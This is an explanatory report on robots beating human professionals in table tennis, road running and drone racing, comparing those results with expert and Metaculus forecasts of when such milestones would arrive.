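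A robot first beat a professional in December, and Sony issued its release about the win four months later. This delay created the same difficulty for forecasters as they had with AlphaGo.

### What changed in a year

Sony's engineers kept the basic design and improved almost every part of it. They credit most of the progress to retraining, which was much quicker than designing a new robot.

The largest change was to the neural networks. This kind of reinforcement learning trains two together. The policy chooses the movements, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which helps distinguish good movements from bad ones during training. Sony roughly doubled the policy to 4.5 million weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and enlarged the critic about eightfold, to 51.5 million. The bigger networks earned substantially more reward in training.

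A single policy also replaced the collection of networks that Ace had used in April 2025. The policy can perform nine skills, one for each combination of three directions (left, middle or right) and three spin instructions (topspin, backspin or free choice). Ace could therefore stay unpredictable without switching between networks.

The training shots also became harder because Sony added balls from the April 2025 matches and from internal sessions with professionals, so the policy practised against strokes of the standard it would face. DeepMind had used a similar cycle of play and retraining, but with amateurs. The method is limited by the need to keep finding stronger people to play against the robot.

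Professional shots left Ace less time to react, so Sony added a term to the reward. The term was larger if the arm was in a position to move freely when it hit the ball. It also grew with the time between the bounce and the hit, and shrank with the distance the robot's base moved during that time. It would therefore be much larger for a robot that had predicted the ball's path early and was already in place than for one that slid across the court after the bounce and hit the ball at full stretch.

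Hirano noticed this behaviour, apparently without knowing about the reward. She said Ace seemed to be waiting wherever she hit the ball. It moved early, stopped and then struck, as the strongest human players do, which made its shots hard to predict.

Sony also improved Ace's serves. It replaced the genetic algorithm with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of what makes a good serve and uses it to choose which serves to try next. In 2025 the simulator used the same toss for every serve, and many promising serves failed on the real arm. The new search varied the toss, so more serves worked on it. Sony also mirrored each serve so that Ace could serve from either side.

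The team now had much more data from hard-fought matches and used it to make the simulator more realistic, revising the models of how the ball flies and how it bounces off the table and the racket.

The engineers removed more than 4 kilograms from the base and fitted stronger motors to the first two joints. Mukai and colleagues calculated that the second joint's old motor had only 6% of its turning force in reserve at the most demanding moments of a match, and that the next size up would raise this to 54%. With these changes, Ace could accelerate harder and put more spin on the ball. The latency of ball detection also fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, and a fast ball travels 3 centimetres in the time saved.

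Sony made all these changes in the same year, so the match results can't show how much each one contributed. Neither Ando nor Sone, who beat Ace in April 2025, appears in the 2026 table, and a rematch with either would have tested its progress more directly. Sony's shot measurements help because they don't depend on who won. They show that Ace hit the ball faster and with more spin than a year earlier. Its shots were about as fast as those of the professionals it faced in 2026, but it couldn't match their heaviest spin.

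### How high Ace might rank

Sony asked Hirano, as the player with the best past ranking, how Ace would do among professionals. She thought it could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men. She said that it made no mistakes in a steady rally and that women without an exceptional serve or great power would struggle to beat it, but that men with either might break through its defence.

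Her estimate for women is plausible. Ace won every match against the women ranked 26th and 31st at the time, some of them presumably by wide margins, since Sony's list includes games of 11–0 and 11–1, but it has not played anyone in the current top 25. Her estimate for men looks too high. None of the men in the table had a current ranking better than 193rd, and Ace had a losing record against two of the four. It lost every match to the man ranked 357th, which should not often happen to a robot as good as the 50th-ranked man.

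A ranking also depends on results against opponents who have had time to prepare. All eight professionals were new to Ace when they first played it, and only Shiomi had a second session in the published results. She won a quarter of her matches in the first session and none in the second, three weeks later. This is slight evidence against the idea that professionals would quickly learn to beat Ace, although Sony may have improved the robot between the sessions. Dürr, who leads the project, regards the question as open. He told Onmanorama that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that his team is still working on this.

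Mukai and colleagues, who built Ace, are more ambitious than Hirano. They believe Ace could defeat the world's top-ranked man with its present hardware if Sony collected more match data and refined the policy, though they accept that the best players' ability to adapt might prevent it. Their forecast is about feasibility and doesn't include a date or a probability.

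## The 5-kilometre race forecast and the Beijing robot half-marathons

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to forecast when AI would be able to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets "using a bipedal robot body". In April 2026, a two-legged robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon about seven minutes faster than the human world record. A half-marathon is more than four times as long as the race in the survey question.

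The forecast was for a 5-kilometre race, but the robot ran a half-marathon, and the record it beat was set at a race in Lisbon a month earlier. So whether the forecast has come true depends on how strictly one reads it.

### How AI Impacts asked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first of the surveys in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked a random subset of the researchers about each task, and only 28 answered the question about the race.

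The question was about when the race would be feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. The race can therefore count as feasible before anyone has built the robot.

Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each a probability and a number of years. The researchers asked the question in two ways, which should give the same answer if people's beliefs are consistent. In the fixed-probabilities version, they asked how many years it would take for the chance that the task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they asked for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

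They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This smooth curve starts at the present and has a long tail, so it gives some probability to very late dates. Its height *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/θ), where *k* sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. The researchers chose the *k* and θ that best fit the three points, but two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points exactly. For someone who answered 5, 10 and 20 years, the best fit gives chances of about 12%, 48% and 92% at those dates instead of 10%, 50% and 90%.

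Finally, the researchers averaged the curves. If one person's curve gives an 80% chance by 2030 and another's gives 20%, the average for that year is 50%. The published median is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

### The dates researchers gave

In 2016, the combined median forecast for the race was 11.8 years, or spring 2028. Answers to the two versions of the question were quite different. According to AI Impacts, the typical respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave a 50% chance after 10 years, in 2026. The typical respondent to the fixed-years version gave 30% within 10 years and 70% within 20. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after 15 years, in 2031.

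Only about 14 people answered each version, so chance may explain part of the five-year gap. But the fixed-years version produced later dates for most of the other tasks too. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the surveys weight them equally.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and around 250 answers for each task. It lists the six tasks whose median forecast was more than ten years away, including wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The race isn't among them, so its median was 2033 or earlier.

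Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts using trimmed means, averages that leave out the most extreme answers. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities version, the date for a 50% chance of winning the race was about 3.5 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The confidence interval for this shift runs from 0.3 to 6.8 years, so researchers had probably become more optimistic, but it is unclear by how much.

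### April 2025

Beijing held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April 2025. Twenty-one robots ran, with safety fences separating them from the human runners, according to the5krunner's *Robots Race Humans in Beijing’s First Humanoid Half Marathon* (2025). Only six finished. Many fell, lost their heads or spun out of control, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record for the Fastest*. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, which is slower than many amateur runners.

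People helped the robots a great deal. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* explains that a robot could run autonomously, follow along or take commands from an engineer with a remote control. Yang and Li (2026), in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*, recall engineers running after their robots carrying computers. Teams could also change a robot's batteries during the race or, for a time penalty, replace the whole robot.

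Even a remote-controlled robot has to control much of its own running. CGTN (2025) put the half-marathon at about 250,000 joint movements. At Tiangong Ultra's speed, that is about 26 a second, far too many for an operator to command one by one. An operator can steer the robot and set its speed, but software has to keep it upright.

### April 2026

The event was much larger a year later. More than 100 teams had entered more than 300 robots by the deadline, and 38% of the teams planned to run autonomously, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). About 12,000 people ran in the human race, separated from the robots by barriers.

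The robots ran the standard half-marathon distance of 21.0975 kilometres and had to finish within 3 hours and 40 minutes. *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (Li, 2026) describes the course as real municipal roads with slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and both hard and soft surfaces. Yang and Li report more bends and hills than on the 2025 course, so an easier route doesn't explain the faster times.

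According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the race organisers released one robot every 30 seconds and timed each with a chip that registered on mats at the start, the checkpoints and the finish. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded battery changes, rule violations and penalties.

Lightning, a 169-centimetre robot made by the Chinese smartphone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. (Its Chinese name is Shandian, and some reports call it Flash.) Its legs are about 95 centimetres long, a design that Honor based on outstanding human runners, and a liquid-cooling system keeps it from overheating. Honor's robots also came second and third, in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). All three robots navigated autonomously.

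Some robots still had trouble. One fell flat at the start line and another bumped into a barrier.

### Remote control and the scoring

Lightning was not the first robot across the line. A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The organisers ranked both kinds of robot together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, to encourage teams to develop autonomous navigation. Sun, in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, gives the planned formulas:

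- Autonomous result = running time + penalties
- Remote-controlled result = 1.2 × running time + penalties

The multiplier raised the fastest robot's time from 48:19 to 57:59, which put it behind all three of Honor's autonomous robots. A remote-controlled robot would have needed to finish in under 42:02 to beat Lightning.

The organisers chose the figure of 1.2, and it doesn't measure how much an operator helps. The two raw times differ by only about 4%, which suggests remote control gave Honor little extra speed in 2026, although two runs are too few to be sure.

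Autonomous robots could also get help. Li notes that the rules allowed people to intervene in four situations but does not list them. razomua.media's *Robot Ran Faster Than a Human* mentions three: a battery change, a switch to a backup robot and a fall. Up to three team members could step in once a judge agreed. The organisers no longer let staff follow the robots on foot and told remote operators to stay in vehicles unless they absolutely had to get out.

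The teams also knew the course in advance. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) promised every team an assistant who could help map the route. Working out its position on a mapped road is easier for a robot than finding its way along an unknown one. Human runners can study a course beforehand too, so this is a smaller advantage than being able to change batteries.

One robot crashed just before the finish and people had to pick it up. BroBible (2026) identifies it as the remote-controlled robot that ran 48:19, but a social media post reproduced in the same article seems to describe the 50:26 winner. If the post is right, the winner had physical help. A few seconds of help at the finish would hardly change the time, but a human runner's time would not count as a record if people had picked the runner up.

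### How fast Lightning ran

Yang and Li give the human half-marathon record as 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda ran in Lisbon in March 2026. TechNode's *Honor's humanoid robot breaks human half marathon record in 50min 26sec* (2026) gives it as 56:42. Lightning beat both times by more than six minutes.

For the 5-kilometre forecast, robots are better compared with 5-kilometre runners, who run faster than half-marathon runners because their race is shorter. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a world record of 12:49 for 5 kilometres on the road in 2021.

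| Runner | Distance | Time | Time per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 7:37 |
| Lightning, 2026 | Half-marathon | 50:26 | 2:23 |
| Honor's remote-controlled robot, 2026 | Half-marathon | 48:19 | 2:17 |
| Jacob Kiplimo, 2026 | Half-marathon | 57:20 | 2:43 |
| Berihu Aregawi, 2021 | 5 km | 12:49 | 2:34 |

Lightning's average pace works out to 11:57 for 5 kilometres, 52 seconds faster than Aregawi's 12:49. A robot may slow down on hills or stop for a battery, so its average pace doesn't give its time for any particular 5 kilometres. But Lightning must have covered at least one 5-kilometre stretch in less than 12:49. The course contains four separate stretches of that length, and four runs of 12:49 would take 51:16, longer than Lightning took for the whole course.

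### Whether the event has occurred

If the survey item were an occurrence question with its exact wording as the resolution criteria, the Beijing race would not resolve it Yes.

Lightning is clearly bipedal. The course was also close enough to "city streets", even though it ended in a park. Barriers kept people out of the way, but road races for human runners close the streets too. The item has no explicit autonomy requirement, but AI Impacts introduced it as one of several "AI tasks", so it is reasonable to require that the robot steer itself, as Lightning did. It is less clear that the remote-controlled robot would qualify.

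The Beijing half-marathon doesn't meet the forecast's conditions for distance or opponents. A 5-kilometre stretch of a half-marathon isn't a 5-kilometre race. Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, presents the result as a win over humans, and Lightning was certainly faster than everyone who ran in the human event. But "the fastest human runners" presumably means people like Kiplimo and Aregawi, and Lightning only beat a time that Kiplimo had set on another course on another day. The robots set off at 30-second intervals in a separate lane, so they didn't race anyone side by side.

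A forecaster could reasonably object that an opponent's presence matters less in running than in table tennis, since another runner can do little to slow a robot down. Times on similar courses are therefore a fair way to compare runners, and athletics keeps its records on this basis. A question on whether a bipedal robot would beat the human record time for any road distance of at least 5 kilometres should resolve Yes on the Beijing result, provided that its criteria allow battery changes and the other help permitted by the rules.

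The next robot half-marathon is due on 18 April 2027, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). If the organisers placed a timing mat at 5 kilometres and published the times, these could be compared directly with the human record at that distance. Meeting the item's exact wording would still require a 5-kilometre race that included very fast human runners.

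### Whether the task is feasible

The researchers forecast when the task would be feasible, and by that standard it almost certainly is now. Honor's robot Lightning is already fast enough, and a 5-kilometre race puts much less strain on its batteries, motors and cooling system than a half-marathon. A shorter race also gives a robot fewer chances to fall. Honor's other two autonomous robots also beat Kiplimo's time, so Lightning's run was not a fluke.

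The main reason for doubt is that the robots have not had to run among people. In a real race, a robot might have to start in a crowd and avoid runners who cut in front of it. The autonomy requirement makes this harder because no operator could steer the robot around them. Robots were still bumping into barriers in April 2026, and a 169-centimetre machine moving at 25 kilometres an hour could badly hurt someone. But a race against a handful of champions on a wide street would involve little crowding, and under the definition a well-resourced laboratory would have up to a year to solve any remaining problems.

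That year also affects when the task became feasible. The survey counts a task as feasible once a laboratory could do it with less than a year's work, which may have been true before the winning robot ran. Honor is a newcomer to humanoid robots, and Du Xiaodi, its engineer, told Yang and Li that it had moved from phones "in just one year". If so, a laboratory that started around the time of the first half-marathon could have had a fast enough robot by the second. The task therefore became feasible some time between about April 2025 and April 2026, and it may already have been feasible on the day of the first race, when Tiangong Ultra took 2 hours and 40 minutes and most of its rivals failed to finish.

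### How far the forecasts missed

The combined 2016 forecast had a median of spring 2028, about two years after Lightning's run, or three years too late if the task became feasible in April 2025. That error is small for a forecast made ten years ahead, and a median date should be too late about half the time.

Respondents to the fixed-probabilities version of the question typically gave 2026 as the year by which the task had a 50% chance of being feasible, and Lightning ran in April of that year. Respondents to the fixed-years version typically gave only a 30% chance that the task would be feasible within ten years, and Lightning ran just weeks before that period ended. This is weak evidence that the fixed-probabilities version works better, because an event with a 30% chance is not very surprising and few people answered each version.

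The 2023 forecast may have been worse than the 2016 one. The researchers made it only two and a half years before Lightning's run, and their median could have been as late as 2033. If so, it was more than seven years too late, even though they had seen seven more years of progress than the 2016 group and gave about nine times as many answers. The 2022 forecast was probably later still. The 2023 revision was in the right direction but probably too small.

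The first half-marathon would not have helped forecasters much. Tiangong Ultra would have needed to run almost three times as fast to match the human record, and a forecaster in April 2025 could reasonably have expected that improvement to take several years. But the results covered only the robots that entered, and the company that would win the next race had barely begun to build humanoid robots.

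The researchers also seem to have put two physical tasks in the wrong order. In 2016, their median forecast for a machine that folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee was 5.6 years, or early 2022, about six years before their forecast for the race. After Lightning's win, Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) described folding laundry as still the harder of the two.

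## Autonomous drones against champion human pilots

In first-person-view (FPV) drone racing, people fly quadcopters, small aircraft with four propellers, through a course of square gates. Each pilot wears goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone, and steers with two joysticks. The drones can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, even indoors. They must pass through every gate in order, and the first to complete a set number of laps wins. An autonomous drone can race a champion's drone on the same course at the same time, and the two aircraft can be almost the same, whereas the robots in Beijing ran in their own lane.

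Pilots can't feel the drone accelerate, so they rely entirely on the video. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that expert pilots take an average of 220 milliseconds to respond to what they see. At 22 metres per second, a drone travels almost five metres in that time. A pilot who clips a gate can break the drone and usually loses the race, but can carry on if the drone still flies.

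### The first autonomous races

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at the first research competition for autonomous drones, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, which is slower than walking. By 2019 the top speed in the same series of competitions was only 2.5 metres per second.

A better-funded contest that year offered $1 million to the best autonomous team and another $250,000 if its drone could then beat a professional pilot. MAVLab, a drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, won the $1 million. Its drone then took 11 seconds to complete a course that the professional, Gabriel Kocher, flew in six, as Pressman (2019) reported in *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million*.

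Autonomous drones later began to beat expert pilots, but only with motion capture, a system of cameras around the course that gives the drone its exact position. Kaufmann and colleagues considered this unfair to the pilots and built Swift, a drone system that raced without it.

### How Swift flew

Swift carried a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Its software used both to estimate how the drone had moved since the start. Small errors in this estimate add up quickly at racing speed, so a neural network also detected the corners of the gates in the camera images. Using a map of the course, the software calculated the drone's position from where a gate appeared in the image and corrected its estimate.

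A second, very small neural network chose how much thrust to apply and how fast to rotate, which are the same commands that a human pilot gives. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. At each step *t*, it received the reward

*r*(*t*) = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term was proportional to *d*(*t*−1) − *d*(*t*), where *d* is the distance to the next gate, so the drone received more reward for approaching the gate faster. The view term rewarded it for keeping the gate in sight of the camera, and the smoothness term discouraged abrupt commands. A crash subtracted 5 points and ended the attempt. Training took 50 minutes on one desktop computer, which simulated 100 drones at once.

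A policy trained only in this simulator would have flown badly, because real air and cameras behave differently from simulated ones. The researchers therefore flew the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds, using motion capture to record its true position. They measured how far Swift's estimates of its position were from the recorded position, and how far the drone's acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three rival methods failed to complete even one lap, while Swift's method still worked.

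### Swift against three champions

Swift raced three pilots in June 2022 in an aircraft hangar near Zurich. The 75-metre course had seven gates, and each race lasted three laps. All the drones had the same weight, shape and motors, and the pilots had a week to practise on the course.

| Pilot | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
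| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and had a winning record against each pilot. It also flew the fastest race, half a second quicker than Vanover's best. The University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted* describes the half-second as a lead over the best human lap, but it was the lead over three laps. The gap on a single lap was 0.16 seconds.

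Kaufmann and colleagues called this the first time, to their knowledge, that an autonomous mobile robot had reached world-champion level in a real-world competitive sport. The claim is fair for that course and hangar, but the researchers had fitted the corrections in Swift's simulator to one course, one aircraft and one set of sensors. Swift also failed when its surroundings looked different from those in training, such as when the room was too bright. A human champion can fly a new course in different light without retraining.

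Each side also had physical advantages. Swift could sense its own acceleration and responded in 40 milliseconds. At the start signal, it took off on average 120 milliseconds before the pilots. The pilots had better video, at 120 frames per second compared with Swift's 30.

Swift lost ten races: it hit the opponent's drone in four, it hit a gate in four, and a human outflew it in two. Excluding the eight collisions, Swift won 15 of 17 races. It was clearly the faster racer, but it lost almost a third of its races by crashing.

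### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The researchers in Zurich had organised the races themselves. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League, which runs races for human pilots, held a competition in which the organisers, rather than the research teams, designed the drone, chose the hall and built the course. They banned motion capture at every stage, including practice, and did not let the teams measure the course precisely. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* reports that the AI teams and the human pilots used the same design of drone.

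The course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, and a run was two laps. The AI teams first flew a time trial, in which each had 15 minutes alone on the course and only its fastest run counted. The best AI drones and the best human pilots then raced one-on-one in a three-round knockout tournament. The event also included a drag race and a race between four AI drones.

MAVLab's system, MonoRace, used one camera and an inertial sensor. Like Swift, it found gate corners in the camera images and compared them with a map. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* states that MonoRace had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe using the gates' known positions. MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page from a rival Czech team, confirms that teams received maps in advance.

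Without motion capture, the Delft team couldn't measure the simulator's errors as the Zurich team had. Instead, it trained a neural network on a wide range of simulated drones, varying properties such as thrust, drag and motor response by up to about 50%. A network that can fly all of these drones has a good chance of flying the real one. The trained network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, and the drone reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres an hour.

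MonoRace won the time trial and the tournament. Its three human opponents were all former world champions of the Drone Champions League.

| Round | MonoRace's time | Human opponent | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent | None |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau | None |
| Final | None | Yuki | None |

None of the three pilots recorded a time against MonoRace, presumably because they crashed, so there is no winning margin. Neither side recorded a time in the final, and Bahnam and colleagues do not explain how the organisers decided it. Under the Zurich rules, the drone that had flown further would have won.

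The best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than MonoRace's semi-final time. This probably exaggerates the gap, because Rousseau and Yuki seem to have slowed down once they were safely ahead. They took 24.07 and 23.06 seconds in their quarter-finals, against AI drones that recorded no time, but 19.71 and 20.74 seconds in later races against other people. MonoRace was also the only AI drone to reach the semi-finals, so the event showed what one team could do and that most other AI drones were still behind the humans.

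### How a drone that crashes can hold the fastest lap

The Delft team trained several networks for the competition and named each after its best time. M16 was the fastest, at just over 16 seconds. M23, the most cautious, completed 88% of its 43 flights. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of its seven.

M17 crashed twice, both times because it turned so hard and shook so much that its acceleration exceeded the 16 g its sensor could measure. The sensor then gave wildly wrong readings, and the drone lost track of its position. The team changed the software to use a predicted acceleration whenever the reading looked implausible, and M17 completed all three of its flights after that. The problem did not show up in simulation, where every network completed roughly 90% of its flights, because the simulator did not include the position errors that caused some of the real crashes.

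Such crashes matter little in a time trial, because only the best run counts. If a drone completes each run with probability *p*, the chance that it completes at least one of *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At M17's overall completion rate of five in seven, a team that makes five attempts has a 99.8% chance of recording a time. To win three knockout races in a row against opponents who always finish, the same drone would have to complete all three, which has a probability of *p*³, or 36%.

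Caution can also lose a race. M23 would have completed three races in a row about 69% of the time, but a run of 23 seconds loses to any pilot who finishes in 20. The right balance between speed and safety depends on the opponent. During a race, human pilots speed up when behind and take fewer risks when ahead. Swift could not do this because it had no information about its opponent and always aimed for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it may have risked too much when leading and too little when behind.

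A time trial is therefore good evidence of how fast a machine can fly, especially if the organisers publish every attempt, but weaker evidence that it would beat a champion in a race. In a race, the other drone stirs up the air and can get in the way, which accounts for four of Swift's losses. MonoRace could not detect other drones. This did no harm against single human opponents, but in the four-drone race it flew into another team's drone and finished third.

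A head-to-head race includes all of this, but its result also depends on the human's mistakes. MonoRace's opponents may have crashed because they had to take risks to catch a faster drone, in which case MonoRace deserves the credit. They may also have crashed for unrelated reasons. The results don't distinguish between the two. A forecaster would learn most from an event that published both the time-trial results and the cause of each loss.

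### January 2026

A human champion won the next major contest, held at the second Abu Dhabi championship on 21 and 22 January 2026. The South Korean pilot MinChan Kim raced a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The drone had just won the AI time trial with a lap of 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Kim and the drone won four races each before Kim won the ninth.

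Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that Kim often let the autonomous drone take the lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race he pushed harder, but stayed far enough back to avoid the turbulent air behind it. The autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover.

Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said the difference between the drone and Kim was that Kim, who had also gone down during the contest, had been able to fly on. She also said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby aircraft could disturb its sensors. Swift had shown the same weaknesses with light and crashes three and a half years earlier. AI drones had become much faster in that time, but they still could not recover from a crash as a person can.

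Kim's 5–4 win appears to be the latest result between a champion and an autonomous drone. The score was too close to show that humans have regained a clear lead, and Swift had beaten Vanover by the same score in 2022. The best AI drones are probably faster than the best pilots on a course they have prepared for, and about as likely to win a race.

News readers could easily get a different impression. *Science Robotics* published the Delft team's paper in October 2026. Live Science ran its story about a drone that outflies the best human pilots nine months after Kim's win, but the race it described was 18 months old. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* dated that race to November 2025, seven months too late.

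### The missing forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of when a drone would beat a champion pilot, though researchers had the goal in mind. *DeepPilot*, a paper on software for racing drones, predicts that "one day" an autonomous drone will beat a human in a race. *AlphaPilot*, from the Zurich group that came second in the 2019 contest, mentions a drone that "could one day beat the best human pilot". Neither gives a year or a probability, so their timing can't be checked against the result. The $250,000 prize of 2019 also set a target, but offering it didn't require anyone to estimate when a team would win it.

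After Swift's races, the University of Zurich wrote that the result had "seemed unattainable just a few years ago". That may be true, but no one can check it. Autonomous drones took almost twice as long as a professional in December 2019 and beat champions in June 2022, which is useful evidence about the speed of progress. The drone results can't show whether experts tend to expect such milestones too early or too late, whereas the AI Impacts surveys can for running.

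A forecast constructed afterwards is a poor substitute for one made in advance, because someone who already knows the answer can choose, perhaps without noticing, the starting point that makes the method look good. Top speeds in the research competitions rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019, or about 60% a year. At that rate, drones would have reached Swift's 22 metres per second in about 2024. But MAVLab's drone reached 9.2 metres per second in the $1 million contest of 2019, and the same growth from that speed gives 2021, so the two estimates fall on either side of the true date.

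Anyone writing a forecasting question would also have had to decide which races counted. The first win over a champion by an autonomous drone without motion capture came in June 2022, but requiring an event run by an independent organiser would have moved the answer to April 2025, almost three years later.

The closest existing forecast, Metaculus' *When will an autonomous car defeat human-driven cars* (2025), is about a win in an official Formula 1 race. A copy of the page shows a median of July 2039, with a range from September 2034 to August 2042, from only six contributors. The forecast is for when such a win will happen rather than when it will become technically possible, so the late date may partly reflect doubts that Formula 1 would admit a driverless car.

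## Open forecasts on football, tennis and humanoid table tennis

Robots have not beaten professionals at football, and no humanoid robot appears to have beaten a professional at tennis or table tennis. Forecasters have put dates and probabilities on the football and tennis milestones. Both are harder in some ways than what Sony's robot Ace and the racing drones have done. Ace stands on a sliding base and can't fall over, but a humanoid has to keep its balance while running and swinging. A football team also has to coordinate eleven players.

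In August 2026, humanoids played with three well-known athletes at the opening of the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Whether such an event bears on a forecast depends on what the players were trying to do. Only a contest, where both sides try to win under agreed rules and someone keeps score, can show that a robot has beaten someone. In a rally, both sides try to keep the ball in play. An exhibition is a show for spectators, and a champion may play as gently or as hard as she likes because the result doesn't count.

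### RoboCup's goal for 2050

Just over three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 40 teams met in Nagoya, Japan, for the first RoboCup, a robot football competition, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The organisers' goal, stated in RoboCup's *Objective*, is for fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning World Cup holders in a match under full FIFA rules by "the middle of the 21st century".

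RoboCup's *2006 Competition in Bremen / Humanoid League* gives a shorter version of the goal, which is to develop by 2050 a team that "can win" against the human world champions. It does not mention FIFA's rules. It also requires only a team capable of winning, while the longer version requires the match to take place, so the World Cup holders would have to agree to play.

RoboCup set this date as a goal to inspire research, not as a forecast. The organisers do argue that 50 years is reasonable, since it took about that long to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo mission, and from the first digital computer to Deep Blue. But the Wrights flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969, which is 66 years, and the same interval from the first RoboCup gives 2063. Both examples are also successes that the organisers picked with hindsight, so they are weak evidence of how long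 a different problem will take.

RoboCup's comparison of football with chess is more useful. A chess position stays still while a player thinks, and both players can see all of it, whereas footballers act at the same time and see only part of the pitch. A chess program receives the position as symbols, but a football robot has to work out where everything is from its sensors. One program controls all the chess pieces on its side, while each footballer makes its own decisions. A robot about to pass has to predict where a teammate will run, and the teammate, with a different view of the pitch, has to make a matching prediction.

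Humanoid robots still play football mostly against one another and in small teams. At the first Games, in August 2025, Tsinghua University's team won the five-a-side event and China Agricultural University's won the three-a-side, each beating a German team in the final (China Daily, 2025). The 2026 opening ceremony included a seven-a-side robot match, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026). Yang Chen, a former Chinese national team player, also faced robots there, but Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) lists this as one of several "human-machine showdowns" and gives no score.

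Running speed is no longer the main obstacle. In the 100-metre heats at the 2026 Games, Tiangong Ultra, which had won the slow half-marathon of 2025, ran 9.39 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that a robot broke the record again on the last day. eWeek's *Galbot Tennis Robot Takes on Humans at Beijing Robot Games* (2026) points out that such times depend on the starting procedure, the timing method and how well the robot can stop after the line. Stopping matters more in football than in sprinting, because players constantly have to stop and turn, often with an opponent leaning on them.

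### Nine forecasters on football

Metaculus' *When will robots win a game of association football* (2023) requires robots to beat professionals, a lower bar than RoboCup's goal of beating the world champions. A May 2025 copy of the page shows a median forecast of December 2044. The middle half of the combined forecast falls between July 2036 and July 2058, with 2.7% of the probability after 2150.

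Only nine people had contributed, too few to show much about what a large crowd would think. If they were a random sample of everyone who might forecast on the question, and each had given a single date, a confidence interval of about 95% for the larger group's median would run from the second-earliest date to the second-latest, leaving out only two of the nine.

The nine forecasters were not a random sample either. They chose to answer, presumably because robots or football interested them, and Metaculus' scoring gives them little reason to revise a forecast that can't be scored for decades. The forecast has also been unstable. In a copy of the page from October 2024, the median was August 2048, with the same number of forecasters. It has since moved almost four years earlier without anyone joining, so one or two people changing their minds may account for the whole shift. By comparison,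 Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros*, about a forecasting tournament, has 207 forecasters.

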